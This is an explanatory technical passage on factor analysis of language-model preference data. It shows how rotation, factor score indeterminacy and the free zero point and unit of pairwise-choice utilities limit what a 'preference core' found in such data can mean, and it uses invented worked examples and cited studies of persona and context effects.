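# Identifying a shared preference factor in language models: rotation, number of factors and anchoring

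## Preference data from many contexts and the factor model fitted to them

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed variables with a few unobserved ones. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, and psychologists have used it since to reduce long tests and questionnaires to a few traits. Researchers now apply it and related methods to large language models. They ask a model hundreds of questions about preferences, arrange its responses in a table and look for a small number of dimensions that explain the answers.

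A model's answers to questions about its preferences depend on the prompt. For example, a model told to play a villain picks different tasks than it does when given no role. Researchers are therefore interested in a preference core, the part of a model's preferences that is supposed to hold whatever the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. The choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value better, and the researchers concluded that value systems had emerged. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, wrapped similar choices in tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, and concluded that the measured preferences belong to the context rather than to the model. This dispute is partly about facts and partly about the mathematical question of what a table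 of answers can determine, however large it grows.

### One model under sixteen prompts

For *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) wrote fifteen paragraph-long persona prompts for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. One prompt describes a mathematician with no patience for tasks that lack a definite answer, another a slacker who avoids effort, and another a man named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They also tested the model without a persona prompt. In all sixteen conditions, the model was shown pairs of tasks and chose which one in each pair to carry out. The pairs came from the same sample of 500 tasks, which included chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that task.

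A *context* is the prompt, persona, language or task framing under which a model answers; Gilg and colleagues had sixteen. An *item* is one outcome, task or statement that the model chooses, ranks or rates; they had 500. The *response matrix* sets out the responses or fitted utilities with items as columns and, in this case, contexts as rows, which makes 8,000 numbers. Here is a miniature with invented figures:

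| Context | Prove a theorem | Write a love story | Draft a threatening letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Mathematician | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Slacker | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Villain | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In the real data the villain was the only persona whose utilities correlated negatively with those of the condition without a persona.

### The factor model

The basic model takes each response apart:

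$$x_{cj} = \mu_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{jk} f_{ck} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

The response to item $j$ in context $c$ is $x_{cj}$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's mean over contexts (1, 0 and −1 in the miniature). A *factor* is an unobserved variable assumed to explain why responses to several items vary together, and the model has $K$ of them. The *factor score* $f_{ck}$ is context $c$'s value on factor $k$, and the *loading* $\lambda_{jk}$ is item $j$'s weight on that factor. The error $\varepsilon_{cj}$ is the part of the response that the mean and the factors leave unexplained. If one factor represented a taste for harm, the threatening letter would have a large positive loading on it, the villain would have a high score, and the product of the two would account for most of the 4 in the bottom corner.

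The formula looks like linear regression. The difference, as Dunson and Crainiceanu (2026), in *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models*, point out, is that nobody observes the predictors, so the scores and the loadings must both come out of the same table. The usual assumptions are that the scores have mean zero and variance one and do not correlate with each other, and that the errors correlate neither with the scores nor among themselves. Two different items $i$ and $j$ then have covariance $\sum_k \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk}$, and item $j$ has variance $\sum_k \lambda_{jk}^2 + \psi_j$, where $\psi_j$ is its error variance. In matrix form,

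$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the items, $\Lambda$ the table of loadings and $\Psi$ a diagonal matrix of error variances. So every bit of covariance between two different items has to pass through the factors.

The covariances do not depend on the item means $\mu_j$, because they are computed from each response's deviation from its item's average. The factors therefore cannot capture a preference that every context shares to the same degree, which is a drawback in a method meant to find what the contexts have in common. For example, if all sixteen personas preferred curing a disease to losing a shoe by the same margin, that preference would appear only in the item means.

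A small example with one factor shows the covariance formula at work. Take three items, standardised to variance one, with loadings 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their correlations are the products 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Dunson and Crainiceanu show how to run the calculation backwards:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{\rho_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.45}{0.40} = 0.81$$

which returns the loading of 0.9, or −0.9. The same steps recover the other two.

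### Factors and principal components

Many language-model studies report principal components instead. A *principal component* is a sum of the columns, weighted to capture as much variance as possible. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variance left by the earlier ones. Singular value decomposition computes them by factoring the centred table into row scores, column weights and a set of sizes. Keeping only the $K$ largest sizes gives the closest rank-$K$ approximation to the table in squared error.

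The factor model is a hypothesis that can be false, because it requires the residuals of different items to be uncorrelated after accounting for the factors. Principal component analysis does not require this, and principal components can be computed for any table, including one of random numbers.

The two methods also give different loadings. For the three items above, the loadings are about 0.89, 0.87 and 0.71 on the first principal component, and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 on the factor. The component accounts for 69% of the total variance and the factor for 57%, but the component implies a correlation of 0.63 between items one and three, when the actual correlation is 0.45. This is because the component includes some of the items' individual error, which raises the loading most for the third item, the one with the most error. The difference between the methods shrinks when hundreds of items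 load on the same factor, because each item's own error then has little effect.

*A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) mentions 85% of the variance as a level at which the retained components represent the data well. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the first two components of the sixteen utility profiles explain 52% of the variance. That is enough to show how the personas lie relative to each other, which is how the researchers used the components, but it leaves out nearly half of the variation.

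### What the rows are

The same formula serves three kinds of table, and the choice of rows decides what a factor can mean.

When the table covers one model and the rows are contexts, all variation within a column comes from the prompts, apart from noise in the fitted utilities. A factor then describes a way in which the model's choices differ between prompts. In psychology the rows are people, and a researcher can at least try to sample them at random from a population. Gilg and colleagues had no population of personas from which to draw their fifteen. For their main experiments they deliberately chose varied personas by clustering the measured utility profiles and taking one persona per cluster, treating profiles that correlated above 0.75 as redundant. This suited their aim of testing whether a measurement trained on one persona works on others, but it makes the variances depend on the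 choice of personas as much as on the model. In the miniature, removing the villain lowers the variance of the letter column from 11.3 to 0.33 without any change to the model.

One response is to stop assuming that the prompts are a sample. Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, treat the factor scores as fixed unknown numbers, one set for each row, rather than as draws from a distribution. This suits hand-written prompts better, but the conclusions then apply only to the contexts in the table.

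Rows can also differ in ways nobody meant to study. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models, crossing five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four prompt components, including the task instruction and the symbols for the answer options. For a substantial share of items, differences between the equivalent versions accounted for more than half of the explained variation. Forced choices in larger models may be less sensitive to rewording. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B compare countries in pairs, paraphrasing produced significant changes in 10% of their tests, and changing the deployment context did so in 37%.

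Other studies use data in which each row is a different model. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The variation within a column therefore comes from differences between models, including their developer, size and training. The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted it as partly a readiness to claim inner experience and partly a tendency to give socially desirable answers. They also collected answers under three prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for the answers of a typical human, and one that asked the model to answer as itself by analogy with human experience. Such data yield a separate covariance matrix for each context. *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor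 analysis* (2025) provides a way to compare these matrices by splitting each into a part common to all, a part specific to that matrix, and error variances.

Comparisons across contexts raise the issue of measurement invariance, the psychometric requirement that a test measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that language models' sensitivity to prompts casts doubt on the related assumption that their traits are stable. A more basic limit is that a factor from this kind of table describes how models differ, so it cannot reveal a preference that all of them hold equally. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, which would leave less variance for a factor analysis across those models to explain.

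Repeated runs do not make up for having few models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items to each of 25 models thirty times. The main factor analysis used 240 of the items and fifteen runs per model, giving 375 rows. Since runs of the same model are not independent, Contreras gave each row a weight of 1/15 and counted the sample as 25. If all the rows were runs of a single model under a single prompt, they would differ only because of the randomness in how the model generates text.

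A three-way array keeps models, items and contexts separate. Trhlik and colleagues built one containing 1,250 utilities, from 5 models, 50 outcomes and 5 contexts. An analyst can stack it into an ordinary table with 25 rows, one for each model in each context, but a factor from that table may reflect differences between models, differences between contexts or a mix of both. Keeping the contexts separate allows them to be compared within each model. The rankings of the 50 outcomes under different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, yet about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The bare question with no framing, which earlier studies had used as their default, was the second most divergent of the five contexts. It should be treated as another context rather than as a context-free measure of the model's preferences.

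### What unlimited data would fix

A feature of a statistical model is *identified* if the distribution of the data determines it, meaning that any two sets of parameter values that imply the same distribution agree on that feature. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949. *A general theory of identification* (2020) quotes his description of the topic: "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

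In the three-item example, the correlations determine the loadings except for their sign. Loadings of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.5 give the same correlations, provided the scores change sign as well. Without the third item, only one correlation remains, 0.72, which is the product of the two remaining loadings. Those loadings could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.96 and 0.75, or any of infinitely many other pairs with the same product. Data from more contexts would make the estimate of 0.72 more precise but would not show which pair is correct.

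With $P$ items and $K$ factors, there are $P(P-1)/2$ correlations and, by Dunson and Crainiceanu's count, $PK - K(K-1)/2$ free parameters in $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. With one factor, two items give one correlation and two parameters, and three items give three of each. With two factors, 500 items give 124,750 correlations and 999 parameters, so language-model studies have plenty of correlations. But the subtracted term, $K(K-1)/2$, accounts for the freedom to rotate the factors without changing the fit, and adding items does not remove that freedom.

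Estimation error is a separate problem, and more data does solve it. If the sixteen contexts were a random sample from a normal distribution, an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.75. If the sample value of $\rho_{23}$ were 0.20, the formula above would give $\lambda_1^2 = 1.62$, an impossible estimate because it exceeds the item's entire variance, even though the loading is identified. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the same distinction between identification and estimation in a study of language-model decisions. For one parameter, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the estimation error by 27%, which no identification argument could have predicted.

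Good fit does not establish identification either, because every one of those pairs of loadings for two items fits the correlation perfectly. Contreras's five-factor model, by contrast, fitted poorly overall, with a comparative fit index of 0.646 where psychometricians usually want at least 0.90, yet its factors reappeared in the other half of the runs. The similarity of the loadings was at least 0.957, where 1 means an identical pattern. This is good evidence that the factors were not a fluke of sampling, but weaker evidence that the data determine the axes. The same rotation rule, applied to two nearly identical correlation matrices, will tend to return nearly the same axes whether or not the data determine them.

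For a claimed preference core, the question is which of its features unlimited data would determine. Unlimited data could mean unlimited repetitions in the same contexts or unlimited new contexts. Gilg and colleagues could repeat their sixteen conditions until they knew the choice probabilities for every pair of tasks as exactly as they liked. To add new contexts, someone would first have to say which contexts count and how often each should appear. Even with unlimited data of both kinds, someone would still have to show that the data, rather than the analyst, determine the core's loadings, its scores, its zero point and the number of other factors.

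## Why rotation leaves the shared factor undetermined

In a factor model, the loadings and scores affect the responses only through their product. Many pairs of loadings and scores have the same product, so the responses cannot show which pair is right. For all the items in context $c$ at once, the model is

$$x_c = \mu + \Lambda f_c + \varepsilon_c$$

where $f_c$ now holds all $K$ of the context's scores. Take any $K \times K$ matrix $M$ that has an inverse. Multiplying by $MM^{-1}$ changes nothing, so it can go between the loadings and the scores:

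$$\Lambda f_c = \Lambda M M^{-1} f_c = (\Lambda M)(M^{-1} f_c)$$

The new loadings are $\Lambda M$ and the new scores are $M^{-1}f_c$. The fitted responses and errors are unchanged for every item in every context, so both versions fit equally well by any measure.

With one factor, $M$ is a single number. Setting it to 2 doubles every loading and halves every score, which only changes the units. With two or more factors, $M$ can also mix them, so the first column of $\Lambda M$ may describe a different preference from the first column of $\Lambda$. Psychometricians call this transformation a rotation, even when $M$ also stretches the axes or changes the angle between them.

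More data would not help, because $M$ also cancels out of the population covariances. If $\Phi$ is the covariance matrix of the scores, then

$$(\Lambda M)(M^{-1}\Phi M^{-\top})(\Lambda M)^{\top} + \Psi = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) modelled the scores of 285 language models on 12 benchmarks with a few underlying skills. Constraints on the axes do not affect the likelihood, so they first chose the number of skills by comparing unconstrained fits. They settled on four, then added the constraints that gave each skill a meaning.

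Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, explain that the same freedom exists when the responses are yes-or-no answers, because the loadings and scores again affect the probability of a yes only through their product. They also prove that if the analyst makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, the data do not exactly determine even the features that rotation preserves. The ambiguity from rotation remains however many items there are, but this extra ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of items, so it probably matters little in a study with hundreds of them.

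### Counting the constraints

The matrix $M$ has $K^2$ entries, so an analyst needs at least $K^2$ constraints to pin it down. *A factor mixture analysis model for multivariate binary data* (2010) splits the count into two steps. Standardising the factors, so that each has variance one and no two correlate, supplies $K$ constraints for the variances and $K(K-1)/2$ for the correlations. That leaves

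$$K^2 - \frac{K(K+1)}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which is the term subtracted in the earlier count of free parameters. The matrices that remain possible are the ones with $MM^{\top} = I$. These turn the axes rigidly or reflect them.

Fixing the angles still leaves the sign and order of the factors open, which gives $2^K \times K!$ equivalent versions.

| Factors | Constraints needed | Supplied by standardising | Still needed | Versions by sign and order |
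|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 384 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 3,840 |

The free sign does little harm if researchers keep it in mind. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) derives directions for 385 personality traits from a language model's internal activity and finds that two principal components explain 59% of their variance. The paper describes each component by its strongest trait pairs without calling either end positive. Plisiecki and colleagues had to choose an orientation to rank their 50 models. With the one they chose, GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest at −10.34 and Command-R7B highest at 8.05. The opposite orientation would reverse the ranking and fit equally well.

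Rotational freedom causes more serious problems when software averages over many solutions. Bayesian programs draw thousands of plausible loading matrices and report their mean. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, warn that the draws switch between equivalent versions, which makes the mean meaningless. An item with a loading of 0.8 in half of the draws and −0.8 in the other half would average to zero and appear unrelated to the factor.

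### Four items and two readings

Suppose a model rates four tasks under many prompts, and a two-factor analysis gives the loadings in the middle columns of the table below. The figures are invented. Each task's ratings have variance one, of which 0.36 is error.

| Item | Factor A | Factor B | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Solve an equation | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
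| Write a love story | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Write a poem | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Factors A and B look like two unrelated preferences, one for maths and one for writing. A prompt can raise either without affecting the other.

The last two columns come from rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The new scores, $(f_A + f_B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_A - f_B)/\sqrt{2}$, are still uncorrelated with variance one. Every item now loads 0.57 on the first rotated factor, which looks like a general willingness to take on tasks. The second looks like a preference for maths over writing.

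Both versions imply the same covariances. The covariance between the two maths items is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with the original loadings and $0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64$ with the rotated ones. Between a maths item and a writing item, it is zero with the original loadings and $0.32 - 0.32 = 0$ with the rotated ones. Both versions also predict the same responses in each context. A slacker persona with scores of −1 on both A and B has rotated scores of −1.41 and 0, and its predicted response to the theorem is 0.8 below the item's mean in both versions.

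A researcher looking for a preference core would tend to choose the general factor because every item loads on it. Another could use the same table to report that the model has two separate preferences and no general one. The fit is the same at any angle of rotation. Turning the axes by 20 degrees instead of 45, for example, gives loadings with absolute values of 0.75 and 0.27.

In practice, software chooses the angle by a rule. Principal component analysis takes the direction with the largest variance first, and exploratory factor analysis often starts from a similar convention. *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016), a medical application of factor analysis, calls the usual starting restrictions arbitrary, which is why analysts tend to rotate again before interpreting the result. Ordering by variance also works only if the factors differ in strength, measured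 by the variance along each direction, or eigenvalue. Cui and Xu require distinct values for this reason in their work on generalized factor models. For the four items, the general factor and the contrast both have an eigenvalue of 1.28 in the part of the covariance matrix that the factors explain, so the rule cannot choose a direction.

A tiny change in the data breaks the tie. Let the covariance between each maths item and each writing item be +0.05 or −0.05 instead of zero:

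| Covariance between the pairs | Eigenvalue, general factor | Eigenvalue, contrast | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 1.38 | 1.18 | general factor |
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | undetermined |
| −0.05 | 1.18 | 1.38 | contrast |

These eigenvalues exclude the error variance. Principal component analysis of the full correlation matrix adds 0.36 to each, giving 1.74 and 1.54, so their order does not change. With either sign, the first component explains 43.5% of the total variance, so a reader cannot tell from this percentage alone whether the component is a general preference or a contrast between two kinds of task.

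A difference of this size is well within sampling error. With sixteen contexts drawn at random, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.26. It would take roughly a thousand contexts for a true average correlation of 0.05 between the pairs to be two standard errors from zero.

Varimax, a popular rotation rule, is steadier in this example. It favours axes on which each factor has some large loadings and many near zero. In both altered cases it gives loadings of 0.80 on one factor and 0.03 in absolute value on the other, so the result still shows separate preferences for maths and writing. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies varimax to language-model evaluations before giving the factors names such as "misconception resistance". Those names describe the varimax axes. The stability is useful, but the result still depends on the loading pattern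 that varimax is designed to favour.

In real data the first component is often much stronger than the second. In the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%, and a small change in the correlations would not reverse their order. The data establish that one direction captures nearly half of the variance. But rotating the loadings of the two components by 45 degrees would divide the same 59.1% into two factors of about 29.6% each. The data therefore do not show whether one broad disposition and a minor one underlie the answers, or two of equal strength.

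### What every rotation leaves unchanged

Several results are the same whichever axes the analyst chooses:

- **The factor space.** This is the set of response patterns that the factors can produce between them. In the example it contains every pattern in which the two maths items move together and the two writing items move together.
- **Communalities.** An item's communality is the part of its variance that the factors explain. It is 0.64 for each of the four items, from $0.8^2$ or from $0.57^2 + 0.57^2$.
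- **Fitted values.** These depend on the product of loadings and scores, so the residuals and the likelihood stay the same too.
- **Held-out predictions.** The best linear prediction of a missing response from the observed ones depends only on the means and covariances, which rotation preserves.

Rotation also preserves the distances between contexts in the space of scores, as long as the factors stay standardised. This supports how Gilg and colleagues used their first two components.

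The version with factors A and B and the version with a general factor make the same held-out predictions for every item, although researchers often treat held-out prediction as the test of whether a model has found something real. Suppose a new context gives a response to the theorem one unit above the mean, and the analyst has to predict the other three responses. With factors A and B, the prediction is 0.64 above the mean for the equation and exactly the mean for the story and the poem. In the other version, the response to the theorem raises the prediction for the poem by 0.32 through the general factor, but it also raises the estimated leaning towards maths, which lowers the prediction by 0.32, so the prediction for the poem is again the mean.

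Good predictions show that the model has captured how the responses vary together, but they cannot show which factor is the core, because an analyst who chose a different core would have made the same predictions. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras note that the rotation problem does not affect prediction or the estimated covariance matrix, but that interpreting the factors remains difficult.

Having each factor predict alone does not separate the candidates in the original example either. Factor A explains 64% of the variance of each maths item and none of the variance of the writing items, while the general factor explains 32% of the variance of every item. Averaged over the four items, both explain 32%, and so does a factor at any other angle. When the covariance between the pairs is +0.05 or −0.05, the comparison only selects the first principal component again. This is the general factor at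 +0.05 and the contrast at −0.05, and each explains 34.5% of the variance.

Predicting utilities from a model's internal activations does not determine the rotation either. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates a task's utility from those activations, on choices made without a persona prompt. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.243 with the utilities under an evil persona, even though the utilities with and without that persona correlated at −0.146. This is good evidence that the personas share some internal representation of preference, which the utilities alone would not have revealed. But every rotation of the factors fitted to the utilities reproduces the same utilities, so the probe's predictions cannot favor one rotation over another.

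Choosing between rotations requires something besides model fit, such as a justified assumption about which items belong to which factor or a suitable pattern in the distribution of the scores.

### Scores stay uncertain even with known loadings

Even with the axes fixed and every loading and error variance known exactly, the factor scores are not determined, because each context has $P$ observed responses but $P + K$ unknowns (one error per item and one score per factor). This *factor score indeterminacy* is separate from rotation because it arises even with a single factor, where there is nothing to rotate.

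The problem is nearly as old as factor analysis. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces it to Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Spearman. Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as Spearman's factor of general intelligence.

With one factor, the size of the problem follows in a few steps. Let $\hat{f}$ be the best linear prediction of the score $f$ from the responses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. The score has variance one, so $\hat{f}$ has variance $\rho^2$. The remainder, $\tau = f - \hat{f}$, has variance $1 - \rho^2$ and does not correlate with any item. Now reverse the remainder:

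$$f' = \hat{f} + \tau \qquad\qquad f'' = \hat{f} - \tau$$

Both sets of scores have variance one. Both have the right covariance with every item, because $\tau$ contributes nothing to it. Both also leave errors that correlate neither with each other nor with the scores. The two sets therefore meet every requirement of the model equally well, and their correlation is

$$\operatorname{corr}(f', f'') = \rho^2 - (1 - \rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

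This is the lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores, because reversing $\tau$ makes the remainders as different as possible. If the responses predict half of the factor's variance, the minimum is zero, so two analysts could assign uncorrelated scores to the same contexts without either making a mistake.

The value of $\rho^2$ depends on the loadings and error variances:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j^2}{\psi_j}$$

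An item with a loading of 0.6 has error variance 0.64 and adds $0.36/0.64 = 0.5625$ to $S$. Four such items give $S = 2.25$ and $\rho^2 = 0.69$.

| Items | Loading of each | $\rho^2$ | Minimum correlation between valid score sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With four items that each load 0.6, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.55. A persona with a predicted score of 0.5 might then score 1.05 in one valid set of scores and −0.05 in another. The first set would place it well above average on the preference, and the second slightly below.

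*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that predicted scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and preferably 80% or 90%. The 50% threshold is lenient, because the minimum correlation between two sets of factor scores that fit the model equally well is then zero. The minimum rises to 0.6 at 80% and 0.8 at 90%. With loadings of 0.6, passing 80% requires eight items and reaching 90% requires sixteen.

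Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that reporting it along with the estimate is the remedy. Peeters agrees that researchers should report it but denies that this solves the problem. The best predictions vary less than the true scores do under the model, so they do not satisfy the model, while infinitely many other sets of scores do. Both sides accept the same formula for $\rho^2$, and anyone who wants to rank contexts on a factor needs to know its value whichever side is right.

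Peeters also shows that the indeterminacy depends on how strong the factor is. If a factor is weak, meaning that few items load on it and their loadings are small relative to the errors, the predicted scores contain almost no information about the true scores. If it is strong, the predicted scores nearly determine the true ones. A large number of items can be enough to make a factor strong. In the table, 500 items with loadings of only 0.2 determine the scores far better than four items with loadings of 0.6. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of items grows without limit, provided that each factor keeps a fixed share of the items and that its nonzero loadings, weighted by the precision of the items, do not shrink towards zero.

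Adding contexts does not reduce this indeterminacy, because the formula already assumes that the loadings and error variances are known exactly. Adding items does reduce it, but does not solve the rotation problem. Peeters's result assumes that other constraints have fixed the axes. Principal component scores avoid the indeterminacy because they are weighted sums of the observed columns, but they are not the scores of the factor model.

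Language-model studies with hundreds of items can determine the scores of a broad factor well, but they may not do so for a narrow one. If only four of 500 tasks load on a taste for harm, each at 0.6, and that factor is uncorrelated with the others, the remaining 496 tasks add nothing to $S$. Two valid sets of scores for the factor could then correlate as low as 0.38.

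## Zero points and units in utilities fitted to pairwise choices

The four-task example above used numerical ratings. Most studies of language-model preferences instead start with choices between two items, and each choice shows only which item was chosen. A statistical model then converts the choices into utilities, which fill the response matrix. The choices don't determine the zero point or the unit of these utilities in any context, so the analyst has to set both.

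### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over both orders records this as a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged choices predicted held-out choices better. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they started with a random set of pairs and repeatedly added pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

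They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which goes back to a 1927 proposal by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In each comparison, item $i$ gets a momentary utility from a normal distribution with mean $u_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the item with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

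where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fitting the model means finding the values of $u$ and $\sigma$ that best reproduce the observed proportions. The means $u_i$ are the utilities that researchers report.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses the example of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in pairs for a semester abroad. With Stockholm's utility set to zero, the Thurstone model gave London a utility of 0.982 and Paris 0.561. The difference of 0.421 implies that 66% of students would choose London over Paris.

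### The missing zero

Both formulas contain only differences between utilities. Adding 10 to the utilities of all six universities would not change any predicted choice, so analysts either set one item's utility to zero or make the utilities sum to zero. A positive utility therefore does not mean that anyone likes the item. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

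Utilities fitted in several contexts have a free additive constant in each context. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, fit a table of utilities with one row per user. They note that adding a different number to each row changes no choice probability, and they centre every row at zero. A response matrix whose rows are contexts has the same invariance.

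Within one context, the choice of zero point rarely matters. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues to GPT-5.1, using 144 teaching scenarios and 102,960 choices. The preferences were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of them. Neither figure depends on the zero point, and ranking the scenarios requires only the differences between their utilities.

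To say that the utility of saving a life rose from one context to another, an analyst needs an item, or an average of items, whose utility stayed the same. Pairwise choices cannot identify one, because adding a constant $c$ to every utility leaves the choices unchanged. Gambles would not help, because a 50% chance of each of two items gains $0.5c + 0.5c = c$, just as a certain item does. Choices between bundles and single items could help if the utilities of two items add up when the model gets both. The bundle would then gain $2c$ and the single item only $c$, so the constant would not cancel, but the zero point would depend on the assumption that utilities add up.

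### The unit comes from the noise

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. The usual solution is to fix the size of the noise, as *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does by setting the standard deviation in the Thurstone model to 1. The units also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. The Bradley–Terry model would put London about 0.68 above Paris for the same 66%, because the logistic distribution is wider than the standard normal.

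Setting the noise to a fixed value is harmless within one context, but using the same value in every context assumes that the choices are equally noisy in each. Suppose a model prefers curing a disease to receiving money in 84% of its choices in one context and 98% in another. If the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1 in both contexts, the gap in utility is about 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so the preference looks twice as strong. But the same percentages would result if the gap were 1 in both contexts and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the second.

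Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, has this effect. When the answer is a single letter, the temperature divides the log-odds of "A" against "B". A model that picks "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. The Bradley–Terry gap doubles from 1 to 2, although the model itself has not changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. This is good evidence that the pattern of preferences is stable, but doubling every utility would leave the correlation unchanged.

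How researchers ask for an answer also affects how decisive a model looks. When Trhlik and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B from reasoning before it compared countries, the share of pairs in which it chose the same country regardless of the order they were presented in rose from 81.6% to 87.7%.

If an item wins every comparison, its estimated utility is infinite. Cattelan describes penalised methods that keep the estimate finite, but the size of the utility then depends partly on the penalty. Measuring the strength of a preference, and not just its direction, requires some inconsistency in the choices.

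### General factors that cancel, and general factors from the anchor

In the factor model, the difference between the utilities of items $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is

$$u_{ci} - u_{cj} = (\mu_i - \mu_j) + \sum_k (\lambda_{ik} - \lambda_{jk}) f_{ck} + (\varepsilon_{ci} - \varepsilon_{cj})$$

If every item has the same loading on a factor, that factor cancels out of every pairwise comparison. In the four-task example, the slacker persona's low general willingness to take on tasks lowered its ratings of all four tasks equally. If the model had chosen between pairs of tasks instead, the slacker would have made the same choices as an average persona. Only the contrast between maths and writing would remain, so an analyst would find one factor instead of the two in the ratings.

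When the loadings are unequal, the choices determine only the differences between them. Loadings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 imply the same choices as 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The first set looks like a general preference that raises the utility of every item, and the second looks like a contrast between two kinds of item. Pairwise choices therefore cannot establish that a factor shifts the utilities of all items in the same direction, a property researchers might expect of a preference core.

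The anchor can also create a general factor. Suppose the utilities of 50 items vary independently across contexts with equal variance, so they have no common factor. Setting the last item to zero means subtracting its utility from all the others in each context. The other 49 columns now share that item's variation, and any two of them correlate at 0.5. Their first principal component explains 51% of the variance. If the analyst uses the same choices but centres each context on its own mean, the first component explains only 2%, given enough contexts. A dominant first component in utilities anchored to one item is therefore weak evidence of a core until the analyst has tried another zero point.

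### Which covariances the choices determine

Psychometricians have worked out exactly what can be identified from studies in which each person compares every pair. The utilities in these studies have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across people, and for a language model, contexts can take the place of people. Tsai (2001), in *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, explains that these paired comparison models have no unique solution because the choices are discrete and depend only on differences between utilities.

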